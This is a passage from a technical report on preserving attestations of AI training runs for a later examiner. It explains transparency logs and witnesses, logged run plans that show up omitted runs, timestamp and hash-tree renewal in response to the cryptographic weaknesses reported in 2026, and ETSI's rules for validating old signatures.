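With timestamps alone, a dishonest developer could keep two sets of attestations and show the examiner the better one. A transparency log publishes its entries in a fixed order, so outsiders can see how many there are and who submitted them. The largest such logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system from 2013 in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue for websites.

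### From submission to proof

In June 2026 the IETF published a general design for such logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an entry is added. The developer signs a statement, which in the example run could contain the root hash of a batch of attestations, and submits it to the log. The log's operator checks the signature and applies a registration policy, a published set of rules about who may submit what. The operator then adds the statement to the end of the log and returns a receipt.

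The log stores its entries as the leaves of a hash tree, like the one for timestamp batches, except that this tree keeps growing. The operator periodically signs the current root. The signed root and the number of entries it covers are together called a signed tree head.

The receipt contains an inclusion proof, which is the list of hashes needed to compute the root from one entry. In a log with a billion entries, that is at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Under the specification *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), the examiner's software computes the root from the entry and the proof, then checks the operator's signature on that root. The specification recommends leaving the root out of the receipt so that software can't mistakenly check the signature against one root and the proof against another.

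A consistency proof shows that an earlier version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a later one. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and six on Tuesday. In simplified form, the two roots are

R_4 = H(h_12 ‖ h_34)

R_6 = H(R_4 ‖ h_56)

Someone who kept R_4 needs only h_56 to compute R_6 and compare it with the root the operator signed on Tuesday. If the operator changed the second entry overnight, the comparison fails. Most pairs of log sizes need more hashes. A sample proof in the specification uses six to connect a 20-entry log with its later 104-entry version.

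### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could maintain two internally consistent logs under the same name and show one to the public and the other to the examiner. Nobody would notice until two people compared their tree heads. Witnesses are independent organisations that routinely make this comparison. Each one remembers the last tree head it signed, asks for a consistency proof to the new one, and signs the new one only if the proof is correct.

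If the examiner requires signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting tree heads can both qualify only if at least 2k − n witnesses signed both. If four of five witnesses must sign, at least three would have to be dishonest or have lost control of their keys for this to happen. The developer should store the witnesses' signatures with each tree head, because the operator's signature alone doesn't show that other people saw the same log.

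### Which frauds come to light

Suppose the developer regrets an attestation from 10 December 2025 and replaces it in 2028. The replacement won't match the logged hash. If the log's operator changes the log to help the developer, the changed log won't match the tree heads from 2025.

Backdating fails for a similar reason. Someone who steals an attestation key in 2029 can sign an attestation that appears to come from 2025, but can add it only at the end of the log, after the entries from the intervening years. An entry's position gives only the latest date it could have been signed, though. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of entries need not match the order of signing, so an early attestation may appear late in the log.

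Like a timestamp, the log doesn't stop a developer from submitting a false attestation on time. Birkholz and colleagues point out that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it. The log helps the examiner because the developer can't later withdraw the statement or deny having made it.

The log also can't contain what nobody submitted.

### A developer who logs only the favourable runs

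Imamura's warning about selectively published audits also applies to logged training runs. A developer might train five models, four of them on pirated books, and log genuine attestations for only the fifth.

Linking records together doesn't solve this problem. The IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft about database access, explains that a hash chain reveals the removal of existing records but not the absence of records that nobody created. A later version adds that a set of receipts with the end cut off still passes every internal check. To detect the cut, the examiner needs a number from another source, such as how many receipts to expect.

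The developer can provide that number by logging a plan before the run starts. A hypothetical plan for the example run could look like this:

| Field | Entry logged on 2 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 7 in the developer's public series |
| Program, data and configuration | One hash for each |
| Servers | 128, with a hash of the list of their PCK certificates |
| Dates | 3 November 2025 to 27 February 2026 |
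| Interval | One entry every four hours, even if there is no new checkpoint |
| Last entry | Total number of entries and hash of the final checkpoint, or the reason for stopping early |

Each later entry contains its own number and the hash of the plan. The run should leave 698 entries: the plan, 696 regular entries and a final entry. Each regular entry also covers any attestations from restarts in the previous four hours.

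| What the developer leaves out | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The entry for checkpoint 435 | The numbers jump from 434 to 436, and eight hours pass between the two entries |
| Everything after 20 January | The entries stop five weeks before the planned end, and there is no last entry |
| All results of run 6 | The log contains a plan for run 6 and nothing else |
| A run without a plan | Nothing in the log |

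The fixed interval matters as much as the numbers because it gives the developer at most four hours to decide what to log. Otherwise, a developer could hold back a week of entries and see how the training turned out before deciding. The interval also lets anyone who monitors the log ask about a missing entry the same day. The IETF's *VTL* (2026), another individual draft, applies this idea to data records in general. It groups them into numbered segments, closes each segment after a set time, and requires an external timestamp.

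The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. The examiner can refuse to consider any run without a logged plan, much as Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting statements that have no receipt. A developer then can't present the best of several secret runs. But the developer could still experiment in secret to learn which settings work, then log a plan only for the run that is likely to look good. Repeating a four-month run on 1,024 GPUs for this purpose would be expensive, but repeating a small run would not.

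Comparing the log with an outside record of computing use can help. The example run uses 128 servers for 2,784 hours, or 356,352 server-hours. If the cloud provider billed the developer for 700,000 server-hours over the same period, the log accounts for about half of them, and the examiner can ask about the rest. This works only if someone other than the developer keeps the outside record, because a developer who owns the data centre controls both sets of numbers. *Disclosure Evidence* has the same problem when one party runs both the database and the gateway that issues the receipts.

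Imamura recommends that relying parties specify in advance which audits they require, so that developers can't choose them. A regulator could do the same for training plans. Tools for checking such plans are at an early stage. *Composite Evidence Verification for SCITT Statement Graphs* (Aoki, 2026) proposes software that compares a set of logged statements with a profile and lists what is missing or out of date, but it too is only a draft.

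### Sigstore and the source of the date

Sigstore is a public service for signing software. The signer gets a certificate that lasts only minutes and then signs. Almost everyone who checks the signature finds that the certificate has expired, just as the examiner will in 2033. Sigstore's software therefore checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. To do this, it needs a date from someone other than the signer.

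In the first version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, that date could come from the log's own clock. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, outsiders can't verify the clock, and the date isn't part of the hash tree, so the operator could change it undetected. An examiner with an entry from this version can check its content and position, but has to trust Sigstore for the date.

Version 2 of Rekor issues no dates. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the signer's software instead gets a signed timestamp from a separate authority, using the RFC 3161 protocol. A forger would then need help from both the timestamping authority and the log's operator. A design like Keylime's, which records policy signatures in Rekor, would also have to collect these timestamps. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a signing tool that will not use the new log unless a timestamping authority is available.

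The new version also dropped Rekor's attestation storage and search index, so developers can no longer rely on Rekor to keep the documents or to find an entry from its hash. Sigstore had planned to add witnesses soon after the release, and NVIDIA's documentation lists them as part of version 2.

### SCITT and the Code Transparency Service

SCITT applies Certificate Transparency's approach to signed statements of any kind. Each statement names an issuer and a subject. If the developer uses the run's number as the subject, an examiner can search for every statement about that run, including later corrections. The log must publish its registration policy as an entry and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the log's checks. A developer can register the same statement in several logs and attach all the receipts to it.

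The architecture and the receipt format are both Proposed Standards, the first level of the IETF's standards track. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's list of documents, shows that a standard interface for submitting statements is awaiting publication. The IETF's steering group is due to consider a receipt format for Microsoft's ledger software on 17 December 2026. None of these documents specifies what a statement about a training run should contain. The list also includes dozens of individual drafts, many about recording the actions of AI agents. One proposes a format for evaluation criteria fixed before a run, and another deals with completeness in logs that contain only hashes.

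Some of SCITT's designers had already planned a log for confidential computing in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the problem that few users can review the source code behind an attestation, and that cloud services often change weekly. In its Code Transparency Service, the provider signs a claim about each new version and registers the claim in the log before deploying that version. A user's software then accepts a server only if its attestation, the provider's claim and the log's receipt all refer to the same program.

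Users don't have to review the code themselves, because an auditor can do it later and hold the provider responsible for what it registered. The provider also can't give one user a version with a back door without leaving a public trace. For the example run, a claim from October 2025 would show that the developer had committed to the training program before using it. The service can issue a receipt showing that no newer claim had replaced it by a given day. The registration policy can require the developer to deposit the source code outside its control, which would help an examiner if the developer later refused to release it or went out of business.

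The prototype built by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues could register 1,550 claims per second, far more than a training run needs. It runs in SGX enclaves, so it has the same kind of weakness as the servers it helps to check. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the enclave could register claims that violate the policy or issue false receipts. An auditor could detect this by replaying the log. The researchers suggest keeping copies of the log with independent organisations in case the cloud provider blocks access.

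Microsoft now runs a service of this kind, called Signing Transparency, but it covers only four of the company's own services, so the example developer couldn't submit training records to it. One of the four is Azure Attestation, which appraises attestations for customers. An examiner with a stored verdict from Azure Attestation could use the log to find out which version of the verifier Microsoft had registered.

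### How long logs last

Certificate Transparency logs are append-only, but they don't stay open indefinitely. Operators divide them into shards, each covering six months or a year of certificates, and retire each shard soon after its period ends. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explained that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs altogether because their annual cloud costs were approaching seven figures and each shard's database had grown to between 7 and 10 terabytes. The shutdown date was 28 February 2026, the day after the example run ended.

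Logs can close at short notice. On 6 January 2026, Roos announced that the certificate authority DigiCert would close two logs on 19 January (*Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown*, 2026). On 26 May, Roos gave nine days' notice for several more (*DigiCert*, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who helps archive such logs, replied that nobody had yet copied two of them. Copying each would take four million requests, or about a month and a half at one request per second. DigiCert postponed closing those two and raised the request rate limit, and Valsorda finished the download on 8 June.

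Valsorda had proposed the archive the previous autumn because Google's mirrors of old logs could not continue forever. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) describes packing each log into files for the Internet Archive, with the signed tree head and enough hashes to check each file independently. A sample log of about 91 million entries takes 61 gibibytes. Archiving a log this way depends on volunteers and public interest, which a small log of training attestations might not attract.

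Rekor also uses yearly shards now, and Sigstore plans to freeze each one shortly after opening the next. The example run continues past New Year, so its entries could be split between two shards, each with its own key. Each of the developer's records contains the hash of the previous one, which links the entries across the shards.

After an operator stops running a log, an examiner can still check a stored receipt offline, using the statement and the log's public key. However, some software may refuse the receipt because of the log's status. McPherrin (2026) noted in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that by January 2026 Chrome's list marked Let's Encrypt's 2025 shards as rejected. As with an expired certificate, the examiner has to find out whether the log misbehaved or merely closed.

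An entry without a stored receipt is harder to verify, because nobody can ask the closed log for a proof. Older Certificate Transparency logs first return only a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and Aas reports that important logs have sometimes missed the deadline. A developer who stored only this promise would have no proof that the entry ever reached the log.

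### What to archive from the log

For each entry, the bundle should contain the statement, the receipt, and a tree head with the witnesses' signatures. It should also include the public keys of the log and the witnesses, the registration policy, and consistency proofs between successive tree heads. In a log of a billion entries, the inclusion proofs for all 698 entries would total less than a megabyte.

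Receipts can also expose a log that loses entries. Microsoft explains that its ledger can recover from a serious failure by starting a successor from the old data, but that a malicious operator could start it from an earlier point and drop the most recent entries. Anyone with a receipt for a dropped entry can prove that the entry existed. An honest operator may also shorten a log if someone steals the key that signs receipts, because SCITT allows the operator to go back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. The developer then has to resubmit any lost entries, and should keep the old receipts to explain why the resubmitted entries have later dates.

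Receipts for the 698 entries can't show that the developer submitted nothing else. To rule out a plan for another run, or a second set of entries for this one, the examiner needs a copy of every shard from the period. The examiner can rebuild each tree from all its entries, compare the root with a tree head that the witnesses signed, and search for the developer's name. The developer should therefore save complete shards before they close, or make sure an independent archive does. A timestamp on the final tree head is also useful, because anyone who later obtained the retired log's key could sign a different final tree head.

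### Confidential details

A public log need not reveal the training data or the model's settings. SCITT allows a statement to contain only a hash of its subject matter, and the developer can show the original to the examiner privately. As Imamura notes, a hash conceals its input only if nobody can guess it. If a competitor knows everything in a configuration file except two settings with 1,000 and 100 plausible values, it can try all 100,000 combinations almost instantly. The developer can prevent this by logging

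H(r ‖ configuration)

where r is a random number of 32 bytes. The bundle must contain r, or the examiner won't be able to match the configuration to the log.

The number and timing of entries also reveal information. Steele and colleagues mention a log that contains only notices of security breaches, where each receipt would reveal how many notices came before it. Outsiders need to count a developer's runs to detect omissions, but they don't need to know how often its servers fail. Logging entries of the same size every four hours conceals the restarts after those failures.

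*CLL* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft, addresses the case where a producer can't publish its entries or register thousands of them a day. The producer keeps the entries in a local log, and a relying party can still check their order and completeness. This keeps more of the run private, but it leaves the developer responsible for preserving the entries. If the developer claims in 2033 to have lost the original behind a logged hash, the examiner will know that something is missing but not what it contained.

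## Renewing the proof before its cryptography weakens

Timestamp tokens and log receipts are signatures too, so the examiner can rely on them in 2033 only if nobody has learned to forge them by then. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use and urged organisations to replace it sooner than planned.

### The algorithms in the example archive

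| Signer | What it signs | Signature | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | TDX attestations, PCK certificates and the chain above them, TCB Info | ECDSA on curve P-256 | SHA-256 |
| AMD | SEV-SNP attestations | ECDSA on curve P-384 | SHA-384 |
| AMD | Certificates for its attestation keys | RSA, 4,096 bits | SHA-384 |
| NVIDIA | GPU attestations, device certificates, manifests | ECDSA on curve P-384 | SHA-384 |
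| Timestamping authorities such as DigiCert and Free TSA | Timestamp tokens | RSA, 4,096 bits | SHA-256 or SHA-512 |

ECDSA is a signature algorithm that uses elliptic curves. The signer chooses a secret number d and publishes the point

Q = dG

where G is a fixed point on the curve and dG means G added to itself d times. Anyone who knows d can compute Q quickly. Getting from Q back to d takes about 2^128 steps on P-256 with the best published general method and about 2^192 on P-384, both far out of reach. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so an attack on elliptic curves need not affect it. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, which is why governments had already planned a move to post-quantum algorithms, designed to withstand such computers.

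### If someone can forge Intel's signatures

Intel's root certificate contains an elliptic-curve public key. An attacker who could compute the matching private key could certify a nonexistent processor, sign an attestation with any measurements and any checkpoint hash, and issue TCB Info that declares the processor fully patched. The attacker would need to break only this one key and would not need a TDX server, so even a very expensive attack might be worthwhile. AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA, so someone who could break only elliptic curves would have to attack each AMD chip's key separately.

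If P-256 signatures could be forged, a forged Intel attestation would look exactly like a genuine one. An undated attestation would then prove nothing, even if the hardware had signed it. An attestation with a timestamp token from 10 December 2025 would keep its value, provided that nobody could forge P-256 signatures on that day and that the token itself is still sound. The token uses RSA, which helps because a discovery that breaks P-256 might not break RSA.

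The timestamp token also has to cover the certificates. Otherwise a dishonest developer could have signed a fake attestation with an ordinary key in 2025, obtained a genuine timestamp for it, and added a forged Intel certificate for that key once P-256 signatures could be forged. The examiner can prevent this by accepting only certificates that were in the timestamped batch.

Log receipts need the same protection, because many transparency logs and witnesses sign with 256-bit elliptic curves. The drand beacon also relies on elliptic curves, and someone who recovered its key could compute future values in advance. Its values from 2025 would still set a valid earliest date unless someone could already compute them in advance in 2025.

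### What is public about the discoveries of 2026

On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, among other results on lattices. Lattices are the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. The group expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms.

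The official warnings concern other, unpublished findings. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US government bodies disclosed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat. A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to accelerate their transition aggressively, starting with high-risk systems.

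On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, described the attacks or said what resources they require. The companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement doesn't make clear whether the problem involves quantum computers.

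The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. The list alone is weak evidence for that, because the NSA doesn't approve any of those algorithms for national security systems anyway, and its guidance doesn't describe them as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But Soghoian also reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack beats its expected security, even an impractical one. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), the experts interviewed saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they spoke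 before the companies' statement of 5 December.

Intel's whole chain uses P-256, so the developer should act as if the suspicion were true. The missing discovery dates matter to the examiner because tokens from the run are early enough if nobody could forge P-256 signatures before mid-2026, but may not be if someone found the weakness years earlier and kept it secret. The two companies known to have these findings also train AI models, which is awkward because an examiner might want to check their records. Nothing public suggests that either could forge an Intel signature in practice, and both have restricted access to the findings.

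### Deadlines for replacing elliptic-curve signatures

A June 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use post-quantum signatures for their most important systems by 2031 and finish the whole transition by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin. National security systems have stricter rules, known as CNSA 2.0, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Where operators can't yet use post-quantum signatures, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap.

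These dates may soon change. NIST issued its final guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. Less than six weeks later, according to Soghoian, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had set targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. *NSA and NCSC Both Push for Immediate PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), a post for the cryptography vendor wolfSSL, reports that the centre now wants organisations to move immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027.

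The chip makers' public plans for attestation keys are less definite. Caliptra, an open-source security component that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA develop for chips, has included hardware for ML-DSA since version 2.0. SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs use for attestation, gained post-quantum signatures in version 1.4. Neither development commits a vendor to a date for a particular server processor or GPU.

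Formats will have to change as well. AMD's current report reserves 512 bytes for the signature, but the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes. Intel's Quoting Enclave is software, so Intel could in principle add a new algorithm with an update. The certificates above it would also need new keys.

None of this will help with the attestations from the example run. The developer has to protect those old signatures by adding newer timestamps that cover them.

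### Evidence Records

Gondrom (2007), in *RFC 4998*, specifies a standard format for successive timestamps, called an Evidence Record. For the example archive, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer obtains a timestamp token for the root of a hash tree, as for the batches during the run. Deleting one item from a batch later doesn't affect the proof for the others.
2. Before the token's signature weakens or its certificate expires, the developer obtains a new token that covers the old one. This is timestamp renewal.
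3. The developer adds each new token to the end of a chain, in order of time. All tokens in one chain use the same hash function for their trees.
4. Before that hash function weakens, the developer hashes the original data again with a stronger one, timestamps the result together with the old chain, and starts a new chain. This is hash-tree renewal.
5. The examiner checks that the first token covers the data, that each later token covers what came before it, and that each renewal happened in time.

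Timestamp renewal is cheap. The run left 813 tokens, and the developer can put them all in one tree and request a single new token. Each old token then needs at most 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, to connect it to the new one. If T_0 is an old token, the new one in its simplest form is

T_1 = timestamp of H(T_0)

T_1 shows that T_0 existed before anyone could forge it. But T_0 contains only a hash of the data, so the link between data and token still depends on the old hash function. Someone who could find a different checkpoint with the same hash could substitute it, and both tokens would fit the substitute just as well. Further timestamp renewals wouldn't help. The developer has to go back to the data while the old hash function is still sound and compute

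T_2 = timestamp of H′(H′(data) ‖ H′(T_0, T_1))

where H′ is the new hash function. Including T_0 and T_1 preserves the earlier dates. With H′(data) alone, T_2 would show only that the data existed at the time of the renewal.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, calls timestamp renewal "simple" and hash-tree renewal "complex". For the example archive, hash-tree renewal requires reading about 32 gigabytes of evidence and a final checkpoint of 500 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes at one gigabyte per second. With all 696 checkpoints, it would take four days. The developer doesn't have to write the software from scratch, because the open-source cryptography library Bouncy Castle has functions for both kinds of renewal, listed in its documentation under *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

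A hash-tree renewal can't include checkpoints that the developer has deleted, though it does protect the records that contain their SHA-256 hashes. But if SHA-256 has failed by 2040 and someone then presents a file as the deleted checkpoint 250, a matching hash will no longer show that the file is genuine.

Hash functions usually fail in stages. Researchers first find collisions, in which an attacker chooses two inputs that have the same hash. Replacing an existing checkpoint is much harder, because the attacker must find a second input that matches a hash already fixed. MD5, an old hash function, has had practical collisions since 2004, but nobody has published a practical way to find a second input that matches an existing MD5 hash. The first collisions in SHA-256 would therefore leave the developer some time to renew the proof. However, a developer who secretly knew how to make collisions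 during the run could have prepared two checkpoints with the same hash.

### What each renewal depends on

The chain works only if each token is still sound when the next one covers it. If g_k is the time in token T_k and f_k is the time at which someone could first forge or replace it, then

g_(k+1) < f_k for every k

and the last token must still be sound when the examiner checks it. The first token must also predate the time at which someone could forge the attestation.

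Weinert and colleagues, whose MoPS scheme combines several long-term storage techniques, separate assumptions about cryptography from assumptions about the people who issue the proofs. The cryptographic assumptions have to hold only until the next renewal. But if a timestamping authority lied about the time in 2025, no later renewal can correct the date. The developer should collect the authority's certificates and revocation data when renewing the proof, because the examiner has to know that the authority's certificate was still valid then.

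A notice in a newspaper has no signature that could weaken, so it needs only hash renewal. A notary-like authority can check the old proof before extending it. In one variant, the authority replaces the chain with a new signed statement that repeats the original date. This is convenient, but a dishonest authority could write an earlier date.

Weinert and colleagues consider Evidence Records the most efficient scheme for protecting and maintaining large numbers of documents, but prefer other schemes for someone who often opens and checks a single folder. The example archive will probably go unopened for years, so Evidence Records suit it well. MoPS lets an archivist switch schemes later if the archive's use changes.

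### A schedule to June 2033

The schedule assumes that the developer used Free TSA during the run. The dates after 2026 are also assumptions.

| Date | Reason | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to February 2026 | The run | Obtains 813 tokens |
| By 10 March 2026 | Free TSA's certificate expires the next day | Timestamp renewal with one RSA token for all 813 |
| December 2026 | The NSA's warning | Timestamp renewal with two RSA authorities, covering all certificates, log receipts and TCB Info, and publication of the root in Bitcoin |
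| 2028 | First authority with post-quantum tokens | Timestamp renewal with a post-quantum token |
| 2030 | Precaution against a weakness in SHA-256 | Hash-tree renewal with SHA-512 and a post-quantum token |
| 2032 | The 2030 token's certificate is about to expire | Timestamp renewal |
| 1 June 2033 | Examination | Hands over the archive and the complete record |

The examiner works backwards from the 2032 token. That token is still sound, so the 2030 token existed before its certificate expired. The 2030 token covers the rehashed data and all the earlier tokens, so the examiner can repeat the reasoning back to the token of 10 December 2025.

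Suppose someone secretly learns to forge RSA signatures in 2027. The post-quantum token of 2028 would come too late, since the forger could have made the older tokens in the months before it. Renewing with RSA every month wouldn't help, because the forger could make those tokens as well. With the Bitcoin entry from December 2026, the examiner could still show that the tokens existed by then, before anyone could forge them. An attack on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses to authorise payments could let thieves take coins, but the dates of its blocks depend on SHA-256 and the computing work behind them.

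For the same reason, the developer shouldn't rely on a single new algorithm in 2028. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK wasn't in production use, but an archive that depended on it would have needed an early renewal. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The developer could pair an ML-DSA token with one that uses SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long, which is inconvenient for websites but not for an archive that needs only a few.

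## How signature standards judge an old signature, and how far that carries over

Electronic signatures on contracts and other documents have the same problem as archived attestations, because the certificate often expires long before people stop relying on the document. The European standards body ETSI gives a detailed procedure for checking such signatures in EN 319 102-1. An attestation is also a signature backed by X.509 certificates, so an examiner can reuse most of the steps.

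ETSI's *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021), a draft of the standard, sets out these steps for advanced electronic signatures (AdES). Some details may differ in the current version, 1.4.1, which contains 17 detailed changes (ETSI, 2024). A 2025 EU regulation lists version 1.4.1 among its references for qualified validation services, which are officially supervised businesses that check signatures for others (EUR-Lex, 2025).

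### Three possible results

The procedure returns TOTAL-PASSED if the cryptographic checks succeed and the signature meets every rule in the checker's policy. It returns TOTAL-FAILED if the cryptographic checks fail, or if there is proof that the certificate was invalid at the time of signing. It returns INDETERMINATE, with a reason code, if the available information supports neither result.

An expired certificate alone gives INDETERMINATE, because the signature may have been made before the certificate expired. TOTAL-FAILED would require proof that it was made afterward. NVIDIA's verifier instead returns an error for any expired certificate. Intel's verification library lets the calling program choose whether to accept expired collateral. According to Intel, the library can accept it and report the expiry in a separate value, which the program may ignore.

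A signature that passes in 2026 may become INDETERMINATE once its certificate expires, then pass again if someone supplies a proof of existence, such as a timestamp. ETSI treats a date that the signer wrote into the signature as weak evidence, although a policy may accept it.

A signature system can prove less about dates than people assume. Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, argue that Estonian practice doesn't reliably establish when someone signed or whether the certificate was valid at that time, although the law requires both.

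### Moving the validation time backwards

When an ordinary check gives INDETERMINATE, the procedure looks for a past date on which the whole certificate chain was still reliable. It needs these inputs:

- the signature and its certificate chain, up to a trusted root
- revocation lists or OCSP replies for the certificates
- proofs of existence for the signature, the certificates and the revocation data
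- a policy that sets the validity model, the maximum age of revocation data and the last date on which each algorithm was reliable

In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Confirm that the certificates form a chain that was valid on some past date. Set the control time, t, to today.
2. Start with the certificate just below the root and work down to the signer's. For each one, find revocation data issued before t, with proof that both the data and the certificate existed by t. If there is none, stop with INDETERMINATE.
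3. If the data lists the certificate as revoked, move t back to the revocation date.
4. If it doesn't, take the newest usable data. If that data is too old to be relied on at t, move t back to the day the issuer published it.
5. If the certificate or the revocation data uses an algorithm that was no longer reliable at t, move t back to the last date on which it was.
6. After the last certificate, compare t with g, the earliest time by which the signature provably existed.

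The signature passes if

g ≤ t and start of signing certificate ≤ g < end of signing certificate

If g is earlier than the certificate's start date, the result is TOTAL-FAILED. Otherwise the result is INDETERMINATE, and the examiner can try again with more evidence.

The control time only moves backwards, ending at a date when the certificates were valid and, as far as the evidence shows, their issuers still controlled their keys. Someone who stole a key after that date couldn't have made a signature that already existed by then.

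If the policy sets no maximum age for revocation data, the procedure uses the interval between the data's issue date and its next-update date. It also ignores a revocation list issued after the certificate expired, unless the issuer keeps expired certificates on its lists.

The proofs of existence usually come from timestamps, which the examiner checks first, starting with the newest. A valid Evidence Record proves that every object it covers existed by the date of the record's first timestamp. ETSI also allows indirect proof. If a 2025 timestamp covers only a file's hash, and a second proof shows that the file existed in 2030, the examiner may accept that the file existed in 2025, provided that the hash function was still reliable in 2030.

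One of ETSI's worked examples shows why the certificates and revocation data need timestamps too. A user signs a document and timestamps the signature, and later someone revokes the intermediate authority's certificate. With only the first timestamp, the result is INDETERMINATE, because whoever had the authority's key could have issued a false certificate with an old date. The result changes to TOTAL-PASSED if a second timestamp, made before the revocation, covers the certificates and revocation lists. The daily batches in the example archive serve the same purpose as this second timestamp.

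### The shell and chain models

The examiner's policy must specify which certificates have to be valid, and when. Under the shell model, every certificate in the chain must be valid at one chosen time. Under the chain model, the signer's certificate must be valid when the signer signs, but an authority's certificate need only have been valid when the authority used it to issue the next certificate. ETSI supports both models and names Germany as a country that uses the chain model.

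The models give different results when a certificate expires after the one above it. Suppose an intermediate certificate is valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2033. On 1 March 2030, the authority holding it issues a PCK certificate valid until 1 March 2037. The table applies the shell model to the date of the signature.

| Date of signature | Shell model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2032 | Valid | Valid |
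| 1 September 2033 | Invalid, because the intermediate certificate has expired | Valid, because the intermediate certificate was in date in 2030 |
| 1 June 2037 | Invalid | Invalid, because the PCK certificate has expired |

Both models give the same result for the example run because every certificate in Intel's chain was in date on 10 December 2025. Standard software rejects the attestation in 2033 because it applies the shell model using the date of the check.

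Under the shell model, any revocation moves the control time back, but under the chain model a revocation does so only if its reason is a compromised key or is unknown. If Intel retired an intermediate authority in 2030 for an administrative reason, a signature made in 2031 could still pass under the chain model but not under the shell model.

### Code signing and backdated revocation

Software publishers sign their programs so that an operating system can check where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it. People keep installing programs after the publisher's certificate expires, so publishers add a timestamp when they sign. Windows, for example, normally still accepts the signature if the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period.

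A timestamp gives less protection when someone steals the key. Suppose a thief uses a publisher's stolen key to sign malware in April and gets a genuine timestamp for it. The certificate authority learns of the theft in June. If it dates the revocation to June, software that compares the timestamp with the revocation date will still accept the malware, because the timestamp is earlier.

The authority can instead backdate the revocation to 1 April. This blocks the malware, but it also blocks the publisher's version from May, which the publisher has to sign again with a new key. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the authority may backdate the revocation to the certificate's first day, and the signatures on all three genuine versions become invalid.

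A chip maker could also invalidate an old attestation by backdating a revocation. If Intel revoked a server's PCK certificate in 2030 and backdated the revocation to 1 November 2025, a timestamp from December 2025 would no longer show that the attestation was signed before the revocation date. Unlike a software publisher, the developer couldn't sign again with a new key.

### Revocation date and invalidity date

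RFC 5280, the internet standard for X.509 certificates, defines two dates for a revoked certificate. The revocation date, which every entry in a revocation list must have, is when the authority processed the revocation. The invalidity date, which is optional, is when the key was known or suspected to be compromised, or when the certificate otherwise became invalid. The standard advises authorities not to set a revocation date earlier than revocation lists they have already published, but the invalidity date can be earlier.

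For website certificates, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, tells authorities to move the revocation date back if they discover that the key was compromised earlier. Its rules, reproduced in *CRL and CRL entry extensions*, describe this as an exception to the practice in RFC 5280, made because some software treats the revocation date as the date of compromise. The rules also discourage authorities from adding anything except the reason for revocation to a revocation list entry, which leaves little room for an invalidity date.

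An examiner therefore needs to know which practice the vendor follows. ETSI's procedure moves the control time to the revocation date. Suppose that a thief had a key from October 2025 and the vendor processed the revocation in 2030 without backdating it. A false attestation that the thief signed and timestamped in December 2025 would pass. If the entry also contains an invalidity date, the safer rule is

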